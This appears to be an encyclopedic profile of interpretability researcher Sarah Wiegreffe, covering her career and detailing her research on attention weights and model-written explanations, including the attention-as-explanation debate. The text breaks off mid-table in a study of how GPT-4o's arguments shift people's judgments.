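# Sarah Wiegreffe: career and research from Georgia Tech to the University of Maryland

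## Education, appointments, collaborators and honors

Sarah Wiegreffe is a computer scientist who works on interpretability, the study of how language models work inside and why they produce a given output. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions and write. She also studies whether people can trust the explanations that come with the models' answers. She joined the University of Maryland as an assistant professor in fall 2025, after a PhD at Georgia Tech and three years as a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle.

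Much of her work depends on the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It is plausible if people find it convincing or acceptable, whether or not it is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, use the example of an AI system that predicts rain. Its explanation might cite atmospheric pressure and cloud formations, or it might cite the anger of the god of thunder. Most people would accept the first and laugh at the second. But if the system actually based its forecasts on the thunder god, the explanation about air pressure would be plausible but not faithful. It wouldn't help the system's designer, who needs to know about the mythology to fix the system.

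In *Research Statement*, written for the academic job market, Wiegreffe argues that people tend to assume a model behaved reasonably whenever its explanation sounds reasonable. A plausible explanation can therefore lead people to trust a model without good reason, and a faithful one that nobody can follow doesn't help its reader decide anything. She credits her 2019 paper with Yuval Pinter, then a fellow PhD student, for proposing that a useful explanation must be both plausible and faithful, and says the field has since widely adopted the idea. The two notions are older, and she cites earlier authors for them in her dissertation. She and Pinter complained that researchers kept conflating the two.

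### Charleston and Georgia Tech

In high school, Wiegreffe liked linguistics and anthropology as well as mathematics and statistics. She recalls in a University of Maryland interview, *Sarah Wiegreffe on Understanding AI Systems*, that data science looked like a way to apply mathematics to something real. Her first programming class intimidated her, but she did well and the professor offered her an internship. The combination of language and machine learning eventually led her to natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

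Wiegreffe earned a bachelor's degree in data science from the Honors College of the College of Charleston (2013–2017), graduating summa cum laude with minors in mathematics and international studies. According to her CV, she was a visiting student at the University of Tartu in Estonia in 2015, where she studied cryptology, computational neuroscience and advanced French. In 2017 she began a PhD in computer science at Georgia Tech with a $5,000 fellowship from the honor society Phi Kappa Phi, which chose 51 new doctoral students across the United States that year. She received a master's degree from Georgia Tech in 2020.

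Her first doctoral project was in health care. She was writing a paper on predicting medical codes from patients' records, and she ran into the problem that has occupied her since: researchers had little insight into how such models reached their conclusions, so nobody could guarantee that an explanation shown to a physician matched the model's actual reasoning. In a profile, UMIACS's *Making AI More Understandable—and Controllable* (2026), she says this realization got her "moving from the explainability side to the interpretability side", that is, away from how explanations affect the people who read them and towards how models acquire abilities and why they produce particular outputs. (UMIACS is the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies.)

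Her publications suggest that she moved toward studying the internals of models more gradually than that account might imply. She was examining a component inside neural networks by 2019, but in 2022 she was still publishing on which explanations people prefer to read. Studies of where models store information and how they process it become prominent among her publications only from 2023.

Her four internships follow a similar drift, out of medicine and into language:

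- In 2018 she worked at Sutter Health, a health care provider in California, on predicting disease from clinical text. Sherry Yan and Jimeng Sun hosted her.
- In 2019 she was at Google's health AI group with Edward Choi, Gerardo Flores and Andrew Dai. The project used unlabeled data to improve predictions of patients' outcomes from records collected over time, and ended in a short paper that she didn't publish.
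- In 2020 she went to Ai2, where Ana Marasović and Noah Smith hosted her for work on interpretability.
- In 2021 she returned to Ai2, this time with Jack Hessel, Swabha Swayamdipta and Yejin Choi, to study how a model can write explanations after seeing only a few examples, and how to get people to evaluate them properly.

Mark Riedl was her doctoral advisor, though apparently not for the whole five years. In the acknowledgments of her dissertation, *Interpreting Neural Networks for and with Natural Language* (2022), Wiegreffe thanks Riedl for guidance over "the past 3 years" and five other professors for support during "an advisor-less period". Riedl therefore probably began supervising her around 2019. She wrote her earlier papers on clinical text with Jimeng Sun and Jacob Eisenstein.

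### The dissertation

Wiegreffe defended the dissertation on May 9, 2022, according to Georgia Tech's public notice, *PhD Defense by Sarah Wiegreffe* (2022). Besides Riedl, the committee members were Alan Ritter and Wei Xu of Georgia Tech, Noah Smith of the University of Washington, and Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine.

The "for and with" in the title refers to two overlapping projects, explaining systems that perform language tasks and using language to explain them. She concentrates on the overlap, and on two forms of explanation. A highlight marks the words in the input that mattered. A free-text explanation is a reason written in ordinary sentences by a person or a model. In one of her examples, the task is to decide whether two statements about a dog conflict. A dog wearing the number eight runs on a track in the first statement and around its yard in the second.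 Highlighting "track" and "yard" leaves the reader to work out the connection, while the free-text explanation states it: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

Free-text explanations communicate better than highlights, which are limited to words already in the input. But the model has to generate free text, and the part of the system that writes a good sentence may not be the part that made the decision. Because highlights come from the input, they are easier to tie to what the model did. Wiegreffe's dissertation gives each form two chapters, the first on testing explanations and the second on producing better ones. Faithfulness is the main standard in three of the four chapters. The last covers plausibility, which she calls "human acceptability" and measures by asking people.

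Much of the literature at the time sorted explanations differently, by whether they came from within the prediction process or from a separate mechanism afterwards. Wiegreffe considered that split muddled because attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes at a given step, come from inside the model, yet somebody still has to extract and combine them before they explain anything. She preferred to ask what an explanation is for. Someone who is debugging a model or looking for hidden bias needs faithfulness. Acceptability matters when there is already good reason to trust a system and the task is to convey that to its users.

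The first of the four chapters grew out of her paper with Pinter. The second came from a collaboration with Pinter and two Northeastern University researchers, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, whose claims about attention she and Pinter had disputed a year earlier. The third and fourth came out of her two Ai2 internships.

### Ai2 and Maryland

After her defense, Wiegreffe returned to Ai2, where she was a postdoctoral researcher from 2022 to 2025. Her advisors were Ashish Sabharwal and Hannaneh Hajishirzi. She also held a courtesy appointment at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering, where she was a member of Hajishirzi's research group, H2Lab.

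The institute shaped her collaborations. Her February 2025 CV lists nineteen peer-reviewed papers, excluding posters and work under review. Noah Smith, previously her internship host and a member of her committee, co-authored four of them, more than anyone else. Riedl and Ai2's Peter Clark each co-authored three. Yonatan Belinkov, who specializes in the inner workings of language models, worked with her on a paper about how models answer multiple-choice questions and then on a large benchmark project that she co-led with Aaron Mueller and Atticus Geiger.

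Wiegreffe became interested in Maryland when she attended a workshop there for early-career researchers in December 2024. She told UMIACS that she liked the department's collegiality and its strength in several areas, calling it "kind of a jack-of-all-trades place." She also wanted to work with the university's Computational Linguistics and Information Processing Lab, since her research spans machine learning and language processing. Another reason was UMIACS's shared computing, which she considers far more efficient than having each professor maintain separate machines.

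She is now an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, with an affiliate appointment at UMIACS. In the department's hiring announcement, *Sarah Wiegreffe Joins UMD’s CS Faculty*, she described her aim as "a science of language modeling" that would help engineers build better systems and improve how people interact with them. Her group has since focused on steering, which means changing a model's behavior without retraining by altering its internal values as it runs, and on whether the reasoning that models write out matches what they do.

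### Honors

Apart from student fellowships and travel money, Wiegreffe's honors date from 2020 to 2024. The area chair awards in the table come from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language processing. An area chair oversees the reviews for a batch of conference submissions. EMNLP is a large language processing conference, and NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference.

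| Year | Honor | What it rewards | How selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Outstanding Intern, Ai2 | Research during an internship; $10,000 and an offer to return | Two or three interns a year, on mentors' nominations |
| 2023 | Outstanding Area Chair, ACL 2023 | Work in peer review | Top 1.5% of area chairs and reviewers |
| 2023 | Top Reviewer, NeurIPS | Work in peer review | About the top 10% of reviewers |
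| 2023 | Rising Star in EECS, Georgia Tech | Promise for an academic career in electrical engineering or computer science | 101 of 290 applicants |
| 2024 | Rising Star in Generative AI, UMass Amherst | Promise for a US faculty career | Nine researchers |
| 2024 | Outstanding Area Chair, EMNLP 2024 | Work in peer review | "Top area chairs", with no percentage |
| 2024 | Rising Star in Machine Learning, Maryland | Promise in machine learning research | Six of 85 applicants |

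Only the intern award was for a specific piece of research. Wiegreffe says she won it for measuring how closely the explanations a model writes are tied to its predictions.

The three Rising Star selections were places at career workshops that varied a good deal in selectivity. The 2023 event accepted about a third of its applicants, according to figures in Northwestern Engineering's *Postdoc Ning Luo Selected for EECS Rising Stars Workshop*, and was open to graduate students and postdocs of underrepresented genders who wanted academic careers. Maryland accepted 7% and paid for travel plus a $500 honorarium. UMIACS's *Rising Stars Workshop Engages Diverse Voices in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the Maryland program as serving early-stage researchers from underrepresented backgrounds. The Amherst workshop, then in its first year, was for current postdocs and students within a year of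 finishing a PhD, and particularly encouraged applicants from underrepresented groups, according to UMass Amherst's *Rising Stars in Generative AI*. These selections were useful for someone about to look for a faculty job, and the Maryland one helped lead to a job there. But they are early-career prizes, and reflect her promise more than the standing of her results.

Wiegreffe has received no comparable award since February 2025. She still lists only the three Rising Star selections in the short biography she uses as an assistant professor. Her newer recognition is a $270,000 grant from the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, which the University of Maryland reported in *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency* (2026).

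### Teaching, mentoring and policy work

At Georgia Tech, Wiegreffe was a teaching assistant for four courses, each with roughly 90 to 215 students. In the largest, a deep learning course in fall 2019, she pushed for the syllabus to cover Transformers, the network design behind most of today's language models. She gave the course's first lecture on them and wrote a programming assignment from scratch. In 2024 she helped teach a tutorial on explanation in the era of large language models at NAACL, the North American conference of the ACL. Her first course at Maryland was a graduate seminar on the interpretability of language models.

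Wiegreffe's teaching page lists twelve students and junior researchers she worked with before Maryland, most of whom published a paper with her. Two of the Ai2 interns led studies that appeared at major conferences. Peter Hase studied whether models trained on easy examples can handle hard ones, and Jack Merullo studied how the frequency of facts in training data relates to the way a model represents them. Another student, Shramay Palta, was doing a PhD at Maryland, so her work with the university's researchers dates from 2023, before the workshop visit.

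Wiegreffe helped organize BlackboxNLP 2022, a workshop on analyzing neural networks for language, and the Actionable Interpretability workshop at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The latter is named after an idea now central to her work, that understanding a model should give people some practical control over it. Her home page also lists her as publicity co-chair for NAACL 2021, which ran a social media project on the people who work in the field.

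Wiegreffe has had modest contact with government. Her list of invited talks includes one titled "What is AI?", given to the Washington State Senate's Committee on Environment, Energy and Technology in December 2023. This was probably at the committee's December 1 work session on artificial intelligence, where the presenters included Microsoft, Salesforce and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Washington Retail's *WR takes part in Senate AI committee work session* (2023). The following year she advised US Senate staffers on explainable AI. In her research statement she says she wants to study how explainable systems could inform policymakers about how models work. She writes that her priority is to build technology that could meet a requirement for AI systems to provide explanations, whether or not lawmakers impose one.

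## Attention weights as explanations, from medical records to a wider debate

After a hospital stay, someone must convert the clinicians' notes into standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and procedures. Hospitals use the codes for billing, and researchers use them to predict how patients will fare. Coding by hand is slow and error-prone. The ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) has over 15,000 codes, and the notes are full of misspellings and odd abbreviations. Nothing in the record links a code to the sentence that justifies it. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) built a neural network that assigns the codes and displays a passage from the notes as the reason for each one.

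### A separate set of weights for every code

The network, CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification), processes a discharge summary in four steps:

1. It converts each word into a vector, a list of 100 numbers.
2. It slides a filter over the text, ten words at a time, and computes a new vector $h_n$ for each position $n$. This vector represents a short stretch of text.
3. For each code $\ell$, it compares every position with a vector $u_\ell$ that it learned for that code. It converts the results into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1.
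4. It averages the position vectors using those weights, and turns the average into a probability that the code applies.

In symbols, with $\sigma$ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for further learned values:

$$\alpha_{\ell,n}=\frac{\exp(u_\ell\cdot h_n)}{\sum_m \exp(u_\ell\cdot h_m)},\qquad v_\ell=\sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}\,h_n,\qquad \hat y_\ell=\sigma(\beta_\ell\cdot v_\ell+b_\ell)$$

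The explanation for a code is the phrase at the position with the largest weight $\alpha_{\ell,n}$. Each code needs its own weights because the evidence for different codes appears in different places in the text. In an example from Wiegreffe's research statement, the words "sustained a fall at home" support the code for home accidents, and a later mention of a subdural hematoma supports the code for a hemorrhage.

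Mullenbach and colleagues trained CAML on 47,724 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an open collection of intensive care records, and tested it on another 3,372. The summaries averaged about 1,500 words and 16 of the 8,922 possible codes. On average, 71% of the eight codes CAML ranked highest for each summary were correct, compared with 58% for a similar network without attention. CAML's F1 score, which combines missed codes and wrongly assigned codes into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.54, compared with 0.42 for the other network.

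Those averages mostly reflect common codes. When rare codes counted as much as common ones, CAML's F1 fell to 0.09. On a smaller task with only the 50 most common codes, the network without attention did slightly better (0.625 against 0.614).

CAML's scores beat the published results of 2018 but are now outdated. Kim and Deng (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, described a system that predicted codes more accurately than human coders. They still concluded that hospitals would need professional coders to use it, given the state of explanation methods.

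To evaluate the explanations, Mullenbach and colleagues showed a physician a snippet from each of four methods for each of 100 predicted codes, without naming the methods. The physician marked the snippets that adequately explained the code, and could mark some as highly informative.

| Method of choosing the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
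| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Word-counting model (logistic regression) | 41 | 18 |
| Network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The method in the second row uses no prediction model and looks for the phrase that best matches the code's name. It did about as well as attention, though the evaluation left out cases where it found no match (about 12% of all pairs of notes and codes), which helped its score. So a physician can find a snippet informative even when it has no connection to how a model reached its prediction. The study relied on one physician, whose ratings measured whether the explanations were plausible, and it did not test whether they were faithful.

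Wiegreffe describes CAML as the first system for this task to give a textual explanation for each predicted code, and says it has "majorly influenced" explainable systems for clinical text.

In a follow-up, *Clinical Concept Extraction for Document-Level Coding*, Wiegreffe, Choi and colleagues (2019) tried without success to improve CAML with cTAKES, a widely used rule-based tool that links phrases in clinical notes to entries in medical dictionaries. They first added the tool's concepts to the input, which left the share of correct codes among the top eight at 71.2%. They then trained the network to predict the tool's output as a side task, which at best made no difference and in some versions cut that share to 49%.

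Wiegreffe and colleagues had hoped that cTAKES would group different wordings of the same condition, but they found that the vast majority of concepts had only one wording in the collection, so there was little to group. The tool's codes were also often too general, such as "heart failure" where the correct code was for acute systolic heart failure.

### The case that attention is not explanation

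Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, cited the CAML paper as one of several claiming that attention makes models interpretable. They added that they didn't mean to single anyone out, since one of them had made the same claim. They objected that nobody had formally tested the underlying assumption that words with high weights are responsible for the output.

They reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that a very different set of weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both ideas on ten datasets, mainly with an LSTM, a type of network that was standard at the time. Their LSTM processed text in both directions, so the vector at each word could carry information from the whole document.

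For the first property, they compared attention with two other measures: how far the prediction moves when a word is deleted, and how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in a word (the gradient). On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. The two other measures generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

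For the second property, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the prediction. In one negative review, the trained network put a lot of weight on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". An alternative set put the weight on "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Heatmaps of the two sets would lead readers to blame different words for the same prediction, and Jain and Wallace point out that both words can't be responsible.

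For example, suppose a review has three words. The network gives each position a score, with negative scores counting toward a bad review, and then takes the weighted average.

| Word | Score | Weighting A | Weighting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | −2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| was | −4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| waste | −5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Weighted average** | | **−4.0** | **−4.0** |

Both weightings give σ(−4), or a 1.8% chance that the review is positive, but the explanation is "waste" under A and "was" under B.

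A score of −4 is odd for "was", but an LSTM can produce it because the vector at "was" includes information from the words around it. If the network treated each word separately, "film" and "was" would score around 0. Weighting A would then give about 5% and weighting B about 27%, so moving the weights would change the answer.

Jain and Wallace's best argument is probably that an attention weight applies to a position in the network, while the heatmap presents it as a weight on a word. This explains their results. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that handles each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from about 0.37 to about 0.65.

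They also reported an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, apparently because a few words revealed the diagnosis. They acknowledged that the trained network might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that one prediction might have several valid explanations, in which case they thought a model should highlight all of them.

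In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and reached a milder verdict. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" which parts of the input matter but is not a fail-safe guide, and that rankings based on gradients were sometimes better.

### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter had commented on drafts of Jain and Wallace's paper, and they first published their disagreement as a blog post. Jain and Wallace revised the paper in response. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in full in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the finding that attention agrees poorly with other measures of importance, but challenged the experiments with alternative weights.

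They had two main objections. First, a network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component and adjusted them separately for each document, so they never showed that any actual network would produce the alternatives. Second, attention offers one explanation, which doesn't have to be the only one. In the example above, three weights have to produce one number, so many combinations will work. The average film review in the dataset has 179 words, which allows far more combinations.

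Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on LSTMs using six of the original datasets, all for binary classification in English. Two contained hospital records (classified by whether a patient has diabetes, and whether anemia is acute or chronic). Two contained opinions about films, one in full reviews (IMDb) and the other in single sentences (SST). The last two contained news articles and newsgroup posts, classified by topic.

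They retrained the network with equal weight on every position. If it does just as well this way, attention wasn't contributing much, and there is little point in reading an explanation from it. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia. It barely changed on news articles (0.964 to 0.960) or newsgroup posts (0.942 to 0.934), so they excluded both datasets. They argued that evidence from these tasks doesn't count against attention, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case (0.831 to 0.822).

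Training starts from random values set by a seed, so two runs of the same procedure produce somewhat different networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks with different seeds to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. Attention was surprisingly stable on SST but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which made Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those patients less impressive. The variation is also awkward for defenders of attention, because if an ordinary rerun changes the explanation, it is hard to say what anyone can learn from it about the prediction.

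**Frozen weights in a simpler model.** Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the LSTM's attention weights and used them in a simple network that processes each word without access to its neighbors. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help. The table gives the simple network's F1 with weights from four sources. The last column uses weights from the fourth test's networks, which were trained to have misleading attention.

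| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | LSTM's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights performed better than equal weights and the weights the simple network learned on its own on all four datasets, though only slightly better on SST. The adversary's weights were much worse on every dataset except anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute that exception to the anemia dataset having mostly positive cases and a few telltale words, which made the useful weights hard to replace.

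This is good evidence that attention finds words informative about the answer, but weaker evidence of faithfulness. The simple network receives only the word itself, while the LSTM has a vector that mixes in the surrounding text, so the LSTM may be using the same position for a different reason.

**Adversarial training.** To answer their own first objection, they trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions while moving attention as far from the original's as possible. For each document, training minimized

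$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. The first term is the gap between their predictions and the second measures how much their attention differs. A larger $\lambda$ rewards different attention more heavily.

They found such networks. On a scale from 0 (the same weights) to about 0.69 (no overlap), the average difference was between 0.41 and 0.51 on the four datasets, with no real loss of F1. On IMDb, they could raise the difference to 0.62 and still score 0.905, but on Diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a difference of 0.65.

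Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they found that Jain and Wallace's method had made it look considerably easier than it is. In one example, the earlier method could shift all the attention to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary had to leave a substantial share on several words.

Despite the double negative in its title, the reply doesn't claim that attention is explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that the adversarial attention weights they found should "provide pause" to anyone who wants one true, faithful account of a prediction from attention. If plausibility is enough, they argue, it doesn't matter that other weights could give the same prediction, but then someone has to ask people what they find plausible, which neither paper did. If the goal is faithfulness, they regard Jain and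 Wallace's demand as well defined and worth testing properly.

In their 2020 summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that they couldn't say with certainty what attention weights reveal about models in general, and advised researchers to run the tests on their own task. Wiegreffe later stated her conclusion as "not all attention mechanisms are faithful".

### Select a passage, then predict from it

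The two sides, including Jain, Pinter, Wiegreffe and Wallace, then wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) together. They designed a system called FRESH that has to be faithful in one specific respect, rather than keep trying to extract an explanation from a finished model.

The method trains a first model on full documents and uses it to score each word's importance. A simple rule then keeps either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage, typically 10% to 30% of the text. A second model learns to make the prediction from the selected text alone. Because it never receives the rest of the document, its prediction can depend only on the selected text.

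The scores themselves don't have to be faithful, so Jain and colleagues could still use attention weights. Attention worked better than gradients on three of their five datasets.

Discarding most of the text lowered scores less than one might expect. On film reviews, the second model scored 0.94 using 30% of the words, compared with 0.95 for a model given the full text. On reports of medical trials, it scored 0.68 using 10% of the words, compared with 0.73. The largest drop was on SST, from 0.90 to 0.81, where the model saw 20% of each sentence, or only three or four words. An earlier select-then-predict system, which trained both parts together, did worse on four of the five datasets and about equally well on the other.

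Jain and colleagues also asked people to make the prediction from the selected passages. With continuous passages, people were right 92% of the time about film reviews and 69% of the time about whether an answer to a reading question was correct. With randomly chosen passages of the same kind, they were right 84% and 65% of the time, and with passages that humans had selected, 99% and 87%. So guaranteeing faithfulness did not make the method's passages especially good explanations for a reader.

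The guarantee is also narrow. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't readily show why it selected a particular passage, or how the second model gets from the passage to its answer. The first gap is serious because the first model processes the whole document, so words outside the passage can still affect the outcome by influencing which passage is selected. If a hiring system selected a paragraph about work experience because of the applicant's name, the second model would use only that paragraph, but the explanation wouldn't show the name's influence.

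### How the dispute looks now

Jain and Wiegreffe reviewed the dispute in a joint keynote on December 7, 2023, at a workshop in Singapore. The organizers had asked researchers with conflicting results to reconcile them in public, according to NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research*. The keynote's abstract, in ACL's *The Big Picture Workshop* (2023), says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to whether attention is explanation.

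In their slides *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) agree that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that both of their searches had found alternative weights. They also give a second reading of the adversarial results, in which even the case that looked best for attention would count against using it as a faithful explanation, because the changes in prediction were small and the variation between random seeds was high. This reading moves some way toward Jain and Wallace's original position. Researchers still have no correct answer to check an explanation against, so they have to argue for whichever test they choose.

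The models had also changed. The LSTMs in the dispute had one layer of attention and produced one set of weights per document, while Transformers have many layers, each with many attention units called heads. Jain and Wiegreffe calculated that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters produces about 160,000 sets of weights for a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They concluded that attention was "no longer very useful" for explaining single predictions, though still important for understanding how Transformers work in general.

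Some researchers still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, and presents its attention weights over sentences as a partial explanation. The paper draws on Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. It also tests whether removing the sentences with the highest weights changes the prediction, a check that the CAML study lacked.

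*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) is more cautious. It examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. The words "Do not" got the same average attention weight, 0.006, whether the model obeyed or failed, and the forbidden word got 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. The paper warns that attention weights are a "routing" signal, which shows where a model draws information from but not what it does with that information.

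## Explanations that models write, and whether they can be trusted

After her work on attention weights and selected passages, Wiegreffe turned to free-text explanations. One question in a commonsense dataset she used is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A person explained the correct answer, "have fun", by writing that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time.

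Language models easily write fluent explanations for their answers, but these may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. A model learns to write explanations by imitating examples, which are mostly reasons that people gave for the correct answer and contain nothing about the model's own workings. A large network could therefore learn to answer questions and to write good explanations as two separate skills. Sharan Narang and colleagues, who trained a model to do both, warned that it could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations, which they sorted into highlights, free text and more structured forms such as chains of facts.

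### Testing whether answer and explanation are connected

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) began by adapting a design from the attention debate. One model read the question and wrote an explanation, and a second model chose the answer from the explanation alone. They used T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Two of their datasets contained commonsense questions with three or five choices. In the third, E-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

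The design worked badly on questions that test common sense. Even with explanations written by people, the second model got only 85% of the three-choice questions right, compared with 90% for a model that also saw the question. With five choices, the scores were 69% and 81%. People write explanations to go with a question, so the explanations often don't make sense without it. When a model wrote the explanations, the second model's accuracy fell to 53% with three choices and 45% with five.

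So Wiegreffe and her coauthors turned to the more common design, where a single model writes an answer and then an explanation. Because this design doesn't guarantee that the two are connected, the researchers proposed two tests for signs of a connection.

One test adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words. If the answers become inaccurate while the explanations stay good, or the reverse, the two can't be strongly linked. To score explanations automatically, the researchers measured how much more often another model answered correctly when given the explanation as well as the question.

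On the three-choice questions, the answers got worse fastest as the noise level (its variance) rose from 15 to 20, and the explanations reached their lowest score at 20. The hamburger question shows the pattern:

| Noise level | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | have fun | people want to have fun and nothing else |
| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 20 | none of the choices | "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
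| 30 | "a indigestion", repeated | none |

The other test checks whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same input words. The researchers used gradients to rank the words by their importance to the answer and to the explanation. They then masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words most important to the explanation, retrained the model, and checked its answers. Accuracy fell more than when they masked random words, but less than when they masked the words most important to the answer. Masking the words important to the answer also made the explanations worse. The model passed both tests on all three datasets.

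Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. For example, two unrelated mechanisms given the same garbled input could both fail at the same noise level, and two people who answered the hamburger question independently would both rely on "hamburger" and "friends". The tests also don't check whether the explanation states the model's actual reason. With no noise, the model's explanation was that having fun is the only thing people are trying to do, which is false and barely explains anything.

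In her research statement, Wiegreffe says she was the first to quantify how faithfully such explanations align with a model's predictions, and that the work showed "high parameter sharing" between the two. The claim about parameter sharing goes further than the tests support, because neither test examines which parameters the model used.

### Explanations that people prefer

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues studied whether people accept a model's explanations. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI model with about 175 billion parameters. They showed it 8 to 24 examples of explained answers, then gave it a new question with its correct answer and had it write the explanation. Crowdworkers compared GPT-3's explanation with one a person had written for the same question. The study collected three judgments for each of 250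 questions per dataset.

GPT-3 did much better when the researchers replaced the datasets' examples with ones they had written carefully themselves. They then added a filter. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each question, three people judged whether each was acceptable, and a smaller model learned from those judgments to pick the best one. The table gives the percentage of judgments that favored GPT-3, followed by the percentage that favored the human explanation. The rest were ties.

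| Source of the human explanations | Examples from the dataset | Researchers' own examples | Own examples plus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E (common sense) | 44.8 / 20.3 | 78.9 / 7.2 | 93.5 / 2.9 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 34.4 / 52.7 | 45.7 / 44.5 | 70.1 / 19.9 |
| E-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 24.8 / 63.6 | 40.7 / 49.6 | 43.2 / 49.9 |

The CoS-E result is less impressive than it looks, because many of the human explanations in that dataset are poor. For one question, the correct answer is that a passage about apples falling from a tree is an example of a math problem, and the human explanation is "webmath is designed to help you solve". ECQA was written to fix such problems, but its explanations also discuss why the other choices are wrong, and the crowdworkers couldn't see those choices. In the filtered ECQA comparison, the crowdworkers agreed with each other only slightly more often than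 chance, so the 70% figure calls for some caution.

For 82% of the commonsense questions, at least one of the five explanations satisfied all three judges. The filter picked one of these explanations for 60% of the questions, compared with 52% for picking the one to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability and 31% for picking at random. A filter that saw only the explanation, without the question, reached 47%, so people's approval apparently depends partly on how an explanation reads, regardless of what it explains.

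These figures measure acceptability and can't measure faithfulness, because GPT-3 was explaining answers the researchers had supplied. When it had to choose the answers itself, it got 51% of the commonsense questions and 46% of the sentence pairs right. So around half of its explanations supported an answer it wouldn't have chosen, and people found those about as acceptable as the others. Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote that they did not condone real-world use of GPT-3's explanations until researchers understood this better.

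In her research statement, Wiegreffe also describes this work as the first to evaluate and improve the acceptability of explanations that models write from a few examples. The paper cites a concurrent study by Marasović and others that also asked crowdworkers how plausible they found GPT-3's explanations.

### How model-written reasons shift people's judgments

If a model can defend answers it wouldn't choose, its arguments might also change what people believe. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with questions of common sense, on which people ought to be hard to sway. Wiegreffe lists the paper under its earlier title, *Everything is Plausible*.

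They took 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge of the world, and used one correct and one wrong answer to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each of the 200 answers. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o's argument for this answer was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and its argument against was that people in many households share one. Neither argument adds any facts about the person in the question.

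People then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings, five for each answer in each condition, and compared them with 1,000 ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments.

| Answers | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
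| Social, correct | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
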